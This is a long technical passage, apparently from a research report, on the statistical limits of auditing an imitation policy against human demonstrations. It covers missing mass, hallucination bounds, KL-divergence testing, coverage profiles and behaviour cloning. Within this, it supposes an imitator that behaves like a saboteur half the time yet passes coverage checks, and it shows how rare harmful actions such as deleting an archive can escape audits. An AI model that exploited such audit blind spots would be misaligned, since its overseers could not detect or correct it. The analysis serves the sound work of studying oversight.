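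One remedy is to choose the classes using the first half of the record and count them in the second half. The second half would very probably contain none of the rare actions that the auditor noticed in the first. The auditor could also use the class of all actions absent from the first half. If actions in this class occur many times in the second half, the auditor gets a good lower limit on their total probability, though not on the probability of any single action.

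### Facts seen once and false statements

A model can match the missing mass and still get individual items wrong, as language models can when they *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala showed that, under certain conditions, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the Good–Turing estimate for facts, which is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once.

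The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. The training data consist of N independent documents, each containing at most one such fact and no falsehoods. There are far more possible falsehoods than facts. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

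The last condition is that the model is *calibrated*. To test this, one groups statements by the probability the model gives them and compares each group's total probability under the model with its total in the language the model learned from. Miscalibration measures the mismatch. With probability at least 99%, the hallucination rate is then at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 · (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√N.

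A calibrated model must assign unseen statements about as much total probability as they really have, which is the missing mass. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once. If so, about half of what a calibrated model generates about lunches would be false. They see no such statistical reason for hallucinations about facts that appear many times or that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

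They also prove that the bound cannot be much higher. Their method memorizes the training facts and spreads a total probability equal to the Good–Turing estimate evenly over all unseen statements. The resulting model is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most that estimate. This imitator's ratio for the unseen statements as a group is close to 1 whenever the missing mass is large. But in this idealized setting people never state falsehoods, so the ratio for each false statement is infinite and no ratio bound holds.

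Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

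(singleton rate) − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − (miscalibration).

If the questions are about birthdays, each has 364 wrong answers. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate falls to about 8%, because the third term is much larger. A matching method again keeps the error rate close to the singleton rate.

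The theorem applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training naturally produces calibration, because a model miscalibrated in the relevant way could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change this calibration. A model that answers only the questions it has memorized and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is not calibrated.

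In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found experimentally that the exact relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration varied considerably with model type, model size and the data, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models to shift probability toward facts the models had learned well.

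Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. They keep the assumptions that facts are scarce and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop calibration. Under these assumptions, any model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, and more training data cannot prevent this as long as the model still innovates. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, because every statement in its training data is true.

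The assumption about unseen statements is less plausible for human actions, since much of what people do follows patterns. An imitator may be justified in assigning a higher probability to a clerk deleting an old backup than to the clerk deleting the whole archive, even if the record contains neither. Without such patterns, an imitator that matches the total probability of unseen actions will assign much of it to actions no human would take.

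## Testing the whole imitator against human samples

Pooling works only for classes of actions that the auditor chose in advance, but a test of the whole distribution would not require that choice. In such a test, the auditor has the imitator's full list of probabilities and N human demonstrations, and tries to bound a single measure of the distance between the imitator and the human. A small upper bound would be evidence that the imitator is close to the human, and a large lower bound could reveal a bad imitator. With KL divergence, both bounds are hard to establish because some actions are missing from the demonstrations.

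### Identical or far apart

Computer scientists call the basic version of this problem *identity testing*. The tester has a complete description of one distribution and samples from another, and must decide whether the two are identical or at least a given distance apart. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) proves that no finite number of samples is enough when the distance is KL(human‖imitator).

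Two actions are enough for the proof. Suppose the imitator files every document and never deletes one. If the human clerk also never deletes, the divergence is zero. If the clerk deletes with some tiny probability t, the divergence is infinite, because the formula contains the term t · log(t/0). Telling these two clerks apart takes about 1/t demonstrations. Since t can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of demonstrations is enough for every such clerk.

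The imitator in this example is harmless. It is at most 1/(1 − t) times as likely as the clerk to take any given action, so the ratio bound holds with C barely above 1. The divergence is infinite because the clerk sometimes takes an action that the imitator never takes.

KL(imitator‖human) is the direction that matters for safety, so we now reverse the example. The imitator deletes with probability t, and the clerk either deletes with the same probability or never deletes. The divergence is again either zero or infinite, and telling the two possible clerks apart again takes about 1/t demonstrations. But the auditor now knows t, because it is one of the imitator's own probabilities. For a given imitator with finitely many actions, some finite number of demonstrations is therefore enough, but that number is at least about 1/p, where p is the probability of the imitator's rarest action. Language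 models give tiny probabilities to an enormous number of texts, so this guarantee is of little practical use for them.

KL divergence can be much harder to test in one direction than in the other. Daskalakis and colleagues note that about √n samples are enough to test KL(human‖imitator) if the imitator's known distribution is uniform over n outcomes. For an imitator that picks evenly among a million actions, that is about a thousand demonstrations. But if the human never takes one particular action of the million, KL(imitator‖human) is infinite, and detecting that the action is missing takes about a million demonstrations.

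An auditor can put an upper limit on KL(imitator‖human) for a simple imitator that takes each action exactly as often as it appears in a record of N human demonstrations. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) cites a result by Agrawal that, with K possible actions, this divergence is at most of the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/N with probability 1 − δ, whatever the human policy. For 1,000 actions and a million demonstrations, that is about 0.001. Even with so small a divergence, the imitator can take some rare actions far more often than the human does. If an action with human probability 1/(100N) appears once in the record, the imitator takes it 100 times as often as the human, but this adds only (ln 100)/N, or about 0.000005, to the divergence.

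### Distances that a finite sample can test

Total variation and *Hellinger distance* are both testable. Hellinger distance is the square root of ½ Σ (√h(a) − √m(a))² and ranges from 0 to 1. The square roots inside the sum make it more sensitive than total variation to differences between small probabilities. A third measure, *chi-squared divergence*, is Σ (h(a) − m(a))²/m(a) when the samples come from the human policy. The table gives the requirements that Daskalakis and colleagues list for n possible actions, without constant factors.

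| The test must accept if | The test must reject if | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| the policies are identical | total variation is at least ε | √n/ε² |
| the policies are identical | Hellinger distance is at least ε/√2 | √n/ε² |
| chi-squared divergence is at most ε²/4 | Hellinger distance is at least ε/√2 | √n/ε² |
| total variation is at most ε/2 | total variation is at least ε | n/log n, for fixed ε |
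| KL(human‖imitator) is at most ε²/4 | total variation is at least ε | n/log n, for fixed ε |
| the policies are identical | KL(human‖imitator) is at least ε² | no finite number |

No trained imitator matches a human exactly, so a useful test has to tolerate small differences. Tolerating a small chi-squared divergence requires no extra samples, but tolerating a small total variation distance or KL(human‖imitator) raises the number of samples required from about √n to nearly n.

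The chi-squared test compares X, the number of times an action appears in the record, with N · m(a), the number that the imitator's probabilities predict. It then adds up

[(X − N · m(a))² − X] / (N · m(a))

over the actions. Subtracting X removes the contribution of chance, so the sum is on average N times the chi-squared divergence. The test accepts if the sum is at most 1.5 · N · ε². It checks actions with an imitator probability below ε²/(100n) only as a group.

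The clerk in the earlier example deletes the archive once in a million actions, and the imitator does so once in a thousand. Their chi-squared divergence is about 0.001. With ε = 0.1, the test has to accept any divergence up to ε² = 0.01, so it will very probably accept this imitator even though it deletes the archive 1,000 times as often as the clerk. It would also accept the imitator if the clerk never deleted the archive, because the divergence would still be 0.001.

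A smaller ε makes the test stricter but requires more demonstrations. If the imitator takes an action with probability q and the human never does, the Hellinger distance between them is about √(q/2). Setting ε that low requires roughly 2√n/q demonstrations. An auditor who chose the action in advance would need only about 3/q demonstrations without it to conclude, by the rule of three, that the human takes it less often than the imitator. The test of the whole distribution is less sensitive to any one action because it covers all of them. Neither method can detect the difference if q is well below 1/N.

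The standard requirements allow the test to be wrong a third of the time, which is too often for a certificate. Repeating the test on fresh demonstrations and taking the majority verdict reduces the error, but getting it down to one in a million takes roughly 200 repetitions, and so 200 times as many demonstrations. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found a cheaper way for total variation. If the auditor draws at least n samples from the imitator, which costs only computing time, the number of demonstrations required is of the order of

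(√(n · ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For large n, lowering the error rate from a third to one in a million multiplies this expression by only about 3.5. The number of possible actions is a bigger obstacle. A reply of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, the square root of which is about 3 × 10²³.

### Testing the ratio bound directly

Privacy researchers have studied almost the same problem. An algorithm that answers questions about a database is *differentially private* if its random answers hardly depend on any one person's record. Pure differential privacy, the strictest version, requires that no set of answers be more than e^ε times as probable with one database as with another that differs in a single record. This is a ratio bound with C = e^ε.

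Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that an outsider with no other information cannot verify a differential privacy bound with any finite number of queries to the algorithm. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the impossibility to procedures that only try to disprove the bound. An auditor of an imitator is somewhat better off because the imitator's side of the ratio is known, which is how 10,000 human demonstrations without a deletion could show that the imitator deletes too often.

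Gilbert and McMillan also describe two ways to make the problem solvable. One is to weaken the bound by adding a slack s, which for an imitator would give m(E) ≤ C · h(E) + s. Verification then takes about 1/s² queries per database. They suggest thinking of s as roughly 10⁻⁸, which would require about 10¹⁶ queries. A larger slack takes fewer queries, but the weaker bound would allow an imitator to give a disastrous action a probability of s even if no human would ever take it.

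The other way is to give the tester a full description of the algorithm's probabilities, which the tester need not trust, and to require that every outcome have probability at least β. The number of queries is then at least of the order of 1/(β · α²), where α is the permitted error in the logarithm of the ratio. If β is one in a million and α is 0.1, that is around 100 million queries. For an imitator, the equivalent would be a proposed human policy and a promise that people take every action with probability at least one in a million. That promise is a structural assumption that already includes the lower limit on human probabilities that the auditor lacks.

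### Why no lower limit can exceed ln N

An auditor who cannot certify a good imitator also faces a limit on measuring how bad a bad one is, as McAllester and Stratos prove. Suppose a method takes the imitator's probabilities and N ≥ 2 demonstrations and outputs a number B that, for every human policy, is no larger than the true KL(imitator‖human) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, for any human policy, B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

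The proof starts by mixing a little of the imitator into the human policy:

h′(a) = (1 − 1/N) · h(a) + (1/N) · m(a).

This blended policy h′ gives every action a a probability of at least m(a)/N, so the ratio m(a)/h′(a) is at most N. KL(imitator‖blend) is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it is at most ln N, however bad the imitator is.

As with Ann and Ben, sampling from the blend is equivalent to tossing a coin before each action. Here the coin lands heads with probability 1/N. The imitator supplies the action on heads, and the human supplies it on tails. By the outlier risk lemma, all N tosses land tails with probability at least 1/4, and then the whole record comes from the human.

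B must be valid for every policy, including the blend, so it exceeds ln N with probability at most δ when the blend produces the record. At least a quarter of the blend's records are ordinary human records. If B exceeds ln N with probability x on human records, it therefore does so with probability at least x/4 on the blend's records. This means x/4 ≤ δ, so x ≤ 4δ.

For a million demonstrations, ln N is 13.8 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence over a long episode can easily exceed that. If an imitator's replies diverge from a person's by 0.1 nats per word on average, a reply of 1,000 words diverges by 100 nats. A distribution-free method would need at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, recorded replies to report a divergence that large reliably. If the imitator does things no human ever does, the true divergence is infinite, but the ceiling for a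 million demonstrations is still 13.8 nats.

A simple case comes close to the ceiling. Suppose the imitator always deletes the archive, and none of N = 1,000,000 demonstrations contains a deletion. The clerk's deletion rate is then at most 3/N with 95% confidence. KL(imitator‖human) is the logarithm of one over that rate, so it is at least ln(N/3), or about 12.7 nats.

Methods that train a neural network to measure KL divergence meet the same ceiling. One common approach uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any bounded score f that the network gives to actions:

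KL(imitator‖human) ≥ (average of f under the imitator) − ln(average of e^f under the human).

If the network scores every sampled imitator action at 100 and every recorded human action at 0, the formula appears to give 100 nats. But once in N times, humans might take an unrecorded action that the network also scores at 100. That action alone would add e¹⁰⁰/N to the human average and bring the result down to about ln N. A 2018 paper by Belghazi and colleagues claimed that such a network could measure these quantities accurately from a moderate number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the paper's proof.

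McAllester and Stratos also prove a similar limit that affects KL(human‖imitator). This divergence equals the imitator's average log loss on human actions minus the *entropy* of the human policy, which measures how varied human behaviour is. Demonstrations are good for estimating the loss, but the auditor also needs a lower bound on the entropy to put an upper bound on the divergence. McAllester and Stratos consider lower bounds calculated from how many actions occur once, twice and so on. With a million demonstrations and δ = 1%, such a bound is at most about 33 nats in roughly 98% of records. Suppose the true entropy of a person's replies is 200 nats and the imitator's loss is 201. The true divergence is 1 nat, but the auditor could usually certify only that it is at most about 168 nats, or some higher figure.

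### Estimates that assume a bounded ratio

Without further assumptions, samples cannot reliably estimate the divergence, even if the estimate is allowed to err on either side. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) shows that every estimator, with any number of samples, has infinite worst-case average squared error over all pairs of distributions.

Their example resembles this one, which has two human clerks, Eve and Frank. The imitator deletes the archive half the time, Eve deletes it once in 100 million actions, and Frank deletes it with probability e^(−50,000,000). KL(imitator‖human) is about 8.5 nats for Eve and about 25 million nats for Frank. A million demonstrations from either clerk will contain no deletion at least 99% of the time, so an estimator will usually have to return the same estimate for both. That estimate is off by at least 12 million nats for one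 of them, and the error can be made arbitrarily large by lowering Frank's probability further.

Bu and colleagues then restrict the problem to pairs whose ratio never exceeds a stated limit. If the first distribution is the imitator and the second the human, this limit is C. For k possible actions, M samples from the imitator and N from the human, the best achievable squared error in the worst case is of the order of

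(k/(M ln k) + kC/(N ln k))² + (ln C)²/M + C/N.

The theorem requires C to be at least (ln k)² and N to be at least on the order of kC/ln k. It also limits how fast M and N can grow relative to k. The error shrinks to zero only if N is much larger than kC/ln k. With a million possible actions and C = 1,000, that means far more than 72 million demonstrations.

A simpler estimator adds a fraction of a count to every action and computes the KL divergence from the resulting frequencies. It needs far more than kC demonstrations, where kC is a billion in the same example. The added fraction keeps the estimate finite by preventing any human probability from being zero, but the probabilities it gives to unobserved actions are invented. The guarantee on the error comes from the assumed limit on the ratio.

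Bu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a bounded ratio in practical applications, and it may well be for their purpose, which is to measure an average. An auditor who wants a certificate can't apply the theorem by assuming the bound, because the bound is what the auditor is trying to prove. If C = 1,000 were already established, the auditor would know without any demonstrations that KL(imitator‖human) is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The data could then show that the average is lower, but a low average would not reduce C.

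More recent work relies on the same kind of assumption. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) bounds the error of a KL estimate for smooth distributions, provided that the ratio of their densities stays within fixed limits. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) starts from a small Hellinger distance, but the KL divergence can still be infinite in that case, so the proof uses a separate lemma to bound the density ratio. That bound follows from assumptions about the distributions under study, so the reasoning is not circular. An auditor would have to justify similar assumptions about people.

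### The minimum width of a confidence interval

Comparing two imitators looks easier than measuring either one's distance from the human. If their policies are m₀ and m₁, the auditor can compute log[m₀(a)/m₁(a)] for each recorded human action a, and the average shows which imitator predicts people better. Under the human policy, the expected value of this log ratio is KL(human‖m₁) − KL(human‖m₀). *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies averages of this kind.

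Their theorem assumes that the human policy has finite KL divergence from each imitator, and that each imitator has finite KL divergence from the other. The auditor knows both imitators exactly and has N ≥ 2 demonstrations. Any confidence interval that is valid with probability 1 − δ for every such human policy then has a width of at least

[KL(m₀‖m₁) + KL(m₁‖m₀)]/N

with probability at least 1 − 8δ.

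The proof adapts the mixing argument of McAllester and Stratos. Mixing a 1/N share of m₀ into the human policy moves the true average in one direction, and mixing in the same share of m₁ instead moves it in the other. The two averages differ by exactly the width in the theorem. At least a quarter of the records from either mixture are indistinguishable from human records, so the interval usually has to contain both averages.

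This minimum is tiny when there are many short demonstrations. If the two divergences add up to 1,000 nats and N is a million, it is 0.001 nats. It matters more when the demonstrations are long episodes, because then N is small and the divergences are large. A second part of the theorem covers an auditor who wants the interval narrower than some fixed width most of the time. With 100 recorded episodes, δ = 1% and the same total of 1,000 nats, the auditor cannot keep the interval narrower than about 37 nats in 90% of records.

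Amalanshu and colleagues call this minimum weak and expect real intervals to be much wider. In some of their experiments, the methods used only samples from all three distributions, which were three-dimensional bell curves. Even with 8,192 samples from each, the average error of one standard method rose from about 0.7 to 160 nats as the divergence between the two distributions being compared rose from 0.3 to 54 nats.

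They also prove a version for testing which of two sampled human groups a known imitator's behaviour resembles more. If N is the size of the larger sample, the interval's width is at least [KL(imitator‖group 0) + KL(imitator‖group 1)]/N, again with probability at least 1 − 8δ. Rare actions can make the interval far wider than this lower bound. The theorem requires the divergences to be finite but sets no upper limit on them, so it allows for a group that behaves like Frank. When one group's sample lacks an action that the imitator sometimes takes, a valid interval must almost always be unbounded, because that group's true rate for the action could be as close to zero as Frank's or closer.

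## What training on demonstrations does control

Training can bring an imitator closer to a human even if nobody can measure the distance between them. Most imitators, including language models that predict the next piece of text, learn by *maximum likelihood*, which means that training looks for the model that gives the recorded human actions the highest total log probability. Roboticists call the same method *behaviour cloning*. Its proven guarantees mostly limit how much less often than a human the imitator takes an action, whereas the ratio bound limits how much more often it does.

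### What the log loss penalizes

The *log loss* for a recorded action a is −ln m(a), where m(a) is the probability the imitator assigns to a. The average loss over the human policy's actions equals the entropy of that policy plus KL(human‖imitator). Training cannot change the entropy, so lowering the average loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

Suppose a clerk shreds a paper in 1% of actions and the imitator does so once in a million. KL(human‖imitator) is then about 0.08 nats, and it grows without limit as the imitator's probability falls toward zero. If instead the imitator shreds 1% of the time and the clerk once in a million, the divergence is only 0.01 nats, even if the clerk never shreds anything. The excess shredding raises the divergence only by taking 1% of the imitator's probability away from things the clerk does.

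*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found both kinds of error in early neural language models, which gave too little probability to rare well-formed sequences and too much to rare ill-formed ones. The loss penalizes the first error only when a rare well-formed sequence appears in the training data, and most never do.

### Adding one to every count

The simplest imitator copies the observed frequencies and gives every unseen action probability zero. If the human ever takes one of those actions, KL(human‖imitator) is infinite. The classical remedy, which Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, traces back to Laplace, is to add one to every count. With k possible actions, an action that appears X times in N demonstrations gets probability

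(X + 1)/(N + k).

Whatever the human policy, KL(human‖imitator) is then at most k/N on average. For 1,000 actions and a million demonstrations, that is 0.001 nats.

In this example an unseen action gets a probability of about 10⁻⁶. If the human's true probability is 10⁻¹², the imitator takes the action a million times as often as the human does. The action's own terms in the two divergences are

KL(human‖imitator): 10⁻¹² · ln(10⁻¹²/10⁻⁶) ≈ −1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats

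KL(imitator‖human): 10⁻⁶ · ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats

The first term is negative because the imitator gives the action too much probability. Taking that probability from other actions adds about 10⁻⁶ nats. Even the second term is only about 1% of 0.001 nats.

If 900 of the 1,000 actions were this rare, the imitator would take one of them about nine times in 10,000 actions, and the human about nine times in ten billion. These 900 actions would add only about 0.0009 nats to KL(human‖imitator) and 0.01 nats to KL(imitator‖human).

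Imitators that act in many different situations can have much larger excesses. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) shows that a standard form of behaviour cloning is equivalent to adding one to every action's count in each situation. If the demonstrators reached a situation 100 times and had ten possible actions, each untried action gets a probability of 1/110, or about 0.9%. In a situation they never reached, every action gets 10%. The paper also proves that KL(human‖imitator) over whole episodes becomes small as demonstrations accumulate. That divergence averages over the situations the human reaches, so a situation that people avoid adds nothing to it, even though the imitator may get there by mistake.

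Modern networks usually produce their output with a softmax function, which gives every action some positive probability. This is true even though they do not add one to counts and can infer a great deal about a new situation from similar ones.

### Why unseen actions get about 1/N

Suppose a clerk files documents in all N demonstrations. The clerk may always file, or may take one unknown other action with probability ln(1/δ)/N. For δ = 5%, that probability is about 3/N, and a clerk who sometimes takes the other action would still file in all N demonstrations about 5% of the time. An imitator that gives the other actions zero probability has infinite KL(human‖imitator) if the clerk sometimes takes one of them, but an imitator that gives them a lot of probability is needlessly inaccurate if the clerk always files.

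*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* shows that the best compromise gives all the unseen actions together a probability of the order of ln(1/δ)/N. The imitator must divide this among them because it cannot tell which one the clerk might take. Mourtada proves that the smallest limit on KL(human‖imitator) that can hold with probability 1 − δ for every human policy is of the order of

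[k + ln k · ln(1/δ)]/N.

Adding the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/k to every count achieves it, where k is the number of possible actions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. A learner may therefore have to give unseen actions more probability when δ is smaller. With ten possible actions, the added count is 1 for δ = 5% and about 2 for δ = one in a billion.

This compromise conflicts with the ratio bound. If the clerk always files, an imitator that gives any other action positive probability violates the bound for every C. But if the imitator gives the other actions zero probability and the clerk does sometimes take one, KL(human‖imitator) is infinite.

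The proof in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation* has the same asymmetry. It limits the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. In the other direction, it compares the estimate only with a version of the true probability smoothed by the same added counts. With an added count of one, smoothing raises the human probability of the 10⁻¹² action above to about 10⁻⁶. The estimate is therefore close to the smoothed probability even though it is about a million times the true one.

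Copying the raw frequencies would be enough if every action had a human probability of at least 32 · ln(k/δ)/N. For k = 1,000 actions, N = 1,000,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, this minimum is about 0.03%. But it is impossible to tell from the demonstrations whether every action meets it.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what next-token prediction does guarantee about rare behaviour. Their interest is in preparing language models for later training, which samples many responses and reinforces the good ones. A good response must therefore be probable enough to turn up among the samples. Their *coverage profile* at a threshold M is

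Cov_M = the probability, for a response a drawn from the human policy, that h(a)/m(a) ≥ M.

Here, a denotes a whole response to a randomly drawn prompt, and a smaller Cov_M means better coverage. Suppose Cov₁₀₀ is 2% and a program can check whether a response is correct. The theorem of Chen and colleagues then implies that if we draw about 920 responses from the imitator and keep the best, our success rate is at most 3 percentage points below that of a single human attempt.

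KL(human‖imitator) is the average of ln[h(a)/m(a)] over human responses, and the coverage profile describes how often this logarithm is large. A small average leaves little room for large values, so for M above e,

Cov_M ≤ KL(human‖imitator)/(ln M − 1).

With a divergence of 0.5 nats, the imitator can underweight at most 8.5% of human responses by a factor of 1,000. This limit could not be much lower.

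Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose a clerk deletes the archive with probability p, and an imitator copies the observed frequency. If N is well above 1/p, the observed frequency is very probably at least p/2, so the imitator underweights deletion by at most a factor of two. If N is smaller, the record may contain no deletions, which makes KL(human‖imitator) infinite. But deletions are only a fraction p of the clerk's actions, and in this case p is at most of the order of ln(1/δ)/N. So with probability 1 − δ, Cov_M is at most of that order for any M of 2 or more.

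The coverage profile restricts the inverse of the ratio that matters for safety. It is large when the imitator gives too little probability to what people do, whereas the ratio bound fails when the imitator gives too much probability to what people rarely or never do. For example, an imitator might toss a coin before each response and act like the human on heads and like a saboteur on tails. It gives every human response at least half its human probability, so Cov_M is zero for every M above 2, even though the imitator acts like a saboteur half the time.

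Measuring the inverse ratio, imitator probability divided by human probability, on human samples would reveal nothing, because for any imitator, the responses that it overweights by a factor of M or more have a total human probability of at most 1/M. A useful check would use samples from the imitator, which are easy to get, but it would also need the human probability of each one, which is hard to compute.

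### What the coverage theorem assumes

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* assumes realizability, independent demonstrations and training that finds the candidate with the highest likelihood. Let R(ε) be the smallest number of representative models such that every candidate's log probabilities are within ε of those of some representative. For M ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_M is at most of the order of

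(1/ln M) · min over ε of [ln R(ε)/N + ε] + [ln R(c · ln M) + ln(1/δ)]/N,

where c is a fixed constant. For a finite list of candidates, this is no larger than the order of [ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ)]/N. The first part of the formula shrinks as M grows. The second allows for responses too rare to appear in the record, and it counts only candidates that differ greatly from one another.

The proof considers a candidate model with poor coverage, meaning one that underweights many human responses by a factor of M. Such a model very probably underweights a similar share of the recorded responses. Each of these lowers its log likelihood by about ln M relative to the true policy, so a model with too many of them cannot have the highest likelihood. Overweighting has no comparable effect on the likelihood, because the responses that a model greatly overweights are mostly absent from the record.

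The assumptions matter even for this direction of the ratio. Chen and colleagues construct an example without realizability in which maximum likelihood chooses between two models and picks the one with worse coverage at least a quarter of the time, however large N is. They also show that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, can produce much worse coverage than the theorem guarantees when responses are long. Adjusting the steps according to the size of the gradient removes this dependence on length.

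Chen and colleagues note that neither KL divergence nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general, because both depend on the unknown probabilities behind the data, so the result usually can't be checked. They make an exception for *distillation*, in which a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available.

Their experiments avoided the problem by using a programmed demonstrator. Small transformers learned to find paths through layered graphs. The demonstrator chose between valid paths by one rule in 90% of the graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10%. The transformers could not learn to tell the two groups apart. KL(demonstrator‖model) kept falling throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened as the model increasingly favoured the majority rule. When the model had many attempts at each graph, coverage predicted its success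 better than KL divergence did.

In practice, researchers measure how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) raised this rate by skipping training examples that the model had already learned well. In one test, each graph had eight valid paths and the demonstrator always took a particular one. Ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest log loss and the highest success rate on a single attempt, but three methods that skipped examples were more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Their lower single-attempt success means they gave more probability to things the demonstrator never did, so better coverage came with more of the excess probability that a ratio bound rules out.

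### How errors grow over an episode

The ratios for single steps multiply over an episode, so even when each one is small, some events can be common for the imitator and rare for the human. Suppose a clerk skips a routine check 1% of the time and the imitator does so 2% of the time. Over 1,000 independent steps, the clerk skips 20 or more checks in about 0.3% of episodes, and the imitator in about 53%. The ratio is 2 for skipping a single check but about 160 for skipping 20 or more.

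Chen and colleagues show how a single rare prompt can cause large errors over long responses. They consider a model with one unknown parameter and prompts of two types. The parameter affects responses only to the rarer type, which has probability 1/(2N). At least half of all records of N demonstrations lack it, and then the learner cannot tell whether the human prefers one token or its opposite at each of the H positions. From this they derive that, for any method that picks a model from this class, there is a human policy for which

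KL(human‖imitator) ≥ H/(4N)

with probability at least 25%. The numbers in their proof give a constant nearer to 1/6 than 1/4, but the dependence on H and N is the same.

On the example's rare prompt, the human picks the preferred token about 88% of the time. An imitator that has never seen the prompt does best to choose evenly between the two tokens, which gives every sequence of ten tokens a probability of about one in 1,000. The human produces the sequence of ten dispreferred tokens less than once in a billion responses to that prompt. The ratio that matters for safety, the imitator's probability divided by the human's, is therefore about 1.7 million for this sequence, and each further dispreferred token multiplies it by 4.2.

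The coverage profile is much less sensitive to length, because a response counts only once however badly the imitator underweights it. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. About 5% of the graphs had forks in half their layers, where the demonstrator followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. A model that guesses at every fork underweights the demonstrator's path by factors of 16, 256 and 4,096 at the three lengths, but these graphs remain about 5% of the total. The divergence measured at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not change. The guessing model also takes paths that the demonstrator never takes, so the ratio bound fails at all three lengths.

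Average performance need not get worse with length either. An older analysis suggested that the gap between a cloned policy and its demonstrator could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that with the log loss, a finite list of candidate policies and a deterministic demonstrator, the gap is at most of the order of

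(largest possible total reward) · ln(number of candidates)/N.

Episode length does not appear in this limit, which assumes that the human policy is one of the candidates (realizability) and that the candidates share parameters across steps. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the reward gap between the imitator and the demonstrator did not grow with episode length when the largest possible total reward was held fixed.

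Related results do put some limit on excess probability. Under realizability, maximum likelihood also keeps the squared Hellinger distance between whole episodes at most of the order of [ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ)]/N. Chen and colleagues use this distance to limit how much human behaviour the imitator underweights. It treats the two policies alike, so the same argument works with them exchanged. The imitator's total probability for everything that it overweights by a factor of 100 or more is at most about 2.5 times the squared distance. It follows that

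m(E) ≤ 100 · h(E) + s for every event E,

where s is of the order of [ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ)]/N. This has the same form as the weakened bound that Gilbert and McMillan proposed for privacy tests.

With a billion candidates and δ = 5%, the numerator is about 24. A million recorded episodes would therefore give a slack of a few in 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the slack to one in a billion would take tens of billions of episodes.

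## Assuming that probabilities vary smoothly or tails have a known shape

Even a million recorded episodes leave a slack of a few in 100,000, so an imitator could, about that often, do something that no human does. To rule this out, the auditor needs a structural assumption that puts a lower limit on the human's probability of unseen actions. The auditor might assume that people take similar actions with similar probabilities, or that the probabilities of rarer and rarer actions shrink in a known pattern.

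### A lower limit from nearby actions

Suppose the auditor can measure the distance d between any two actions, and assumes that the logarithm of the human's probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*, with L as the Lipschitz constant. If x′ is a common action and x is an unseen action at distance d from it, then

h(x) ≥ h(x′) · e^(−Ld),

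and therefore

m(x)/h(x) ≤ m(x) / [h(x′) · e^(−Ld)].

For example, a clerk emails a report to the accounts department in 10% of actions, and the record never shows the clerk emailing it to the whole company. With L = 2 and d = 3, the clerk's probability of sending the company-wide email is at least 0.1 · e^(−6), or about one in 4,000. If the imitator sends that email once in 1,000 actions, its ratio is at most about 4. With d = 10, the lower limit falls to about two in 10 billion, and the auditor can certify only that the ratio is at most about 5 million.

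Uncertainty about the common action's probability has little effect. If the clerk emails the accounts department 1,000 times in 10,000 demonstrations, the probability of that action is above 9.5% with 95% confidence, which raises the first ratio from 4.0 to 4.2. The same calculation covers every action near x′ at once, so the auditor does not have to divide the permitted error among thousands of unseen actions.

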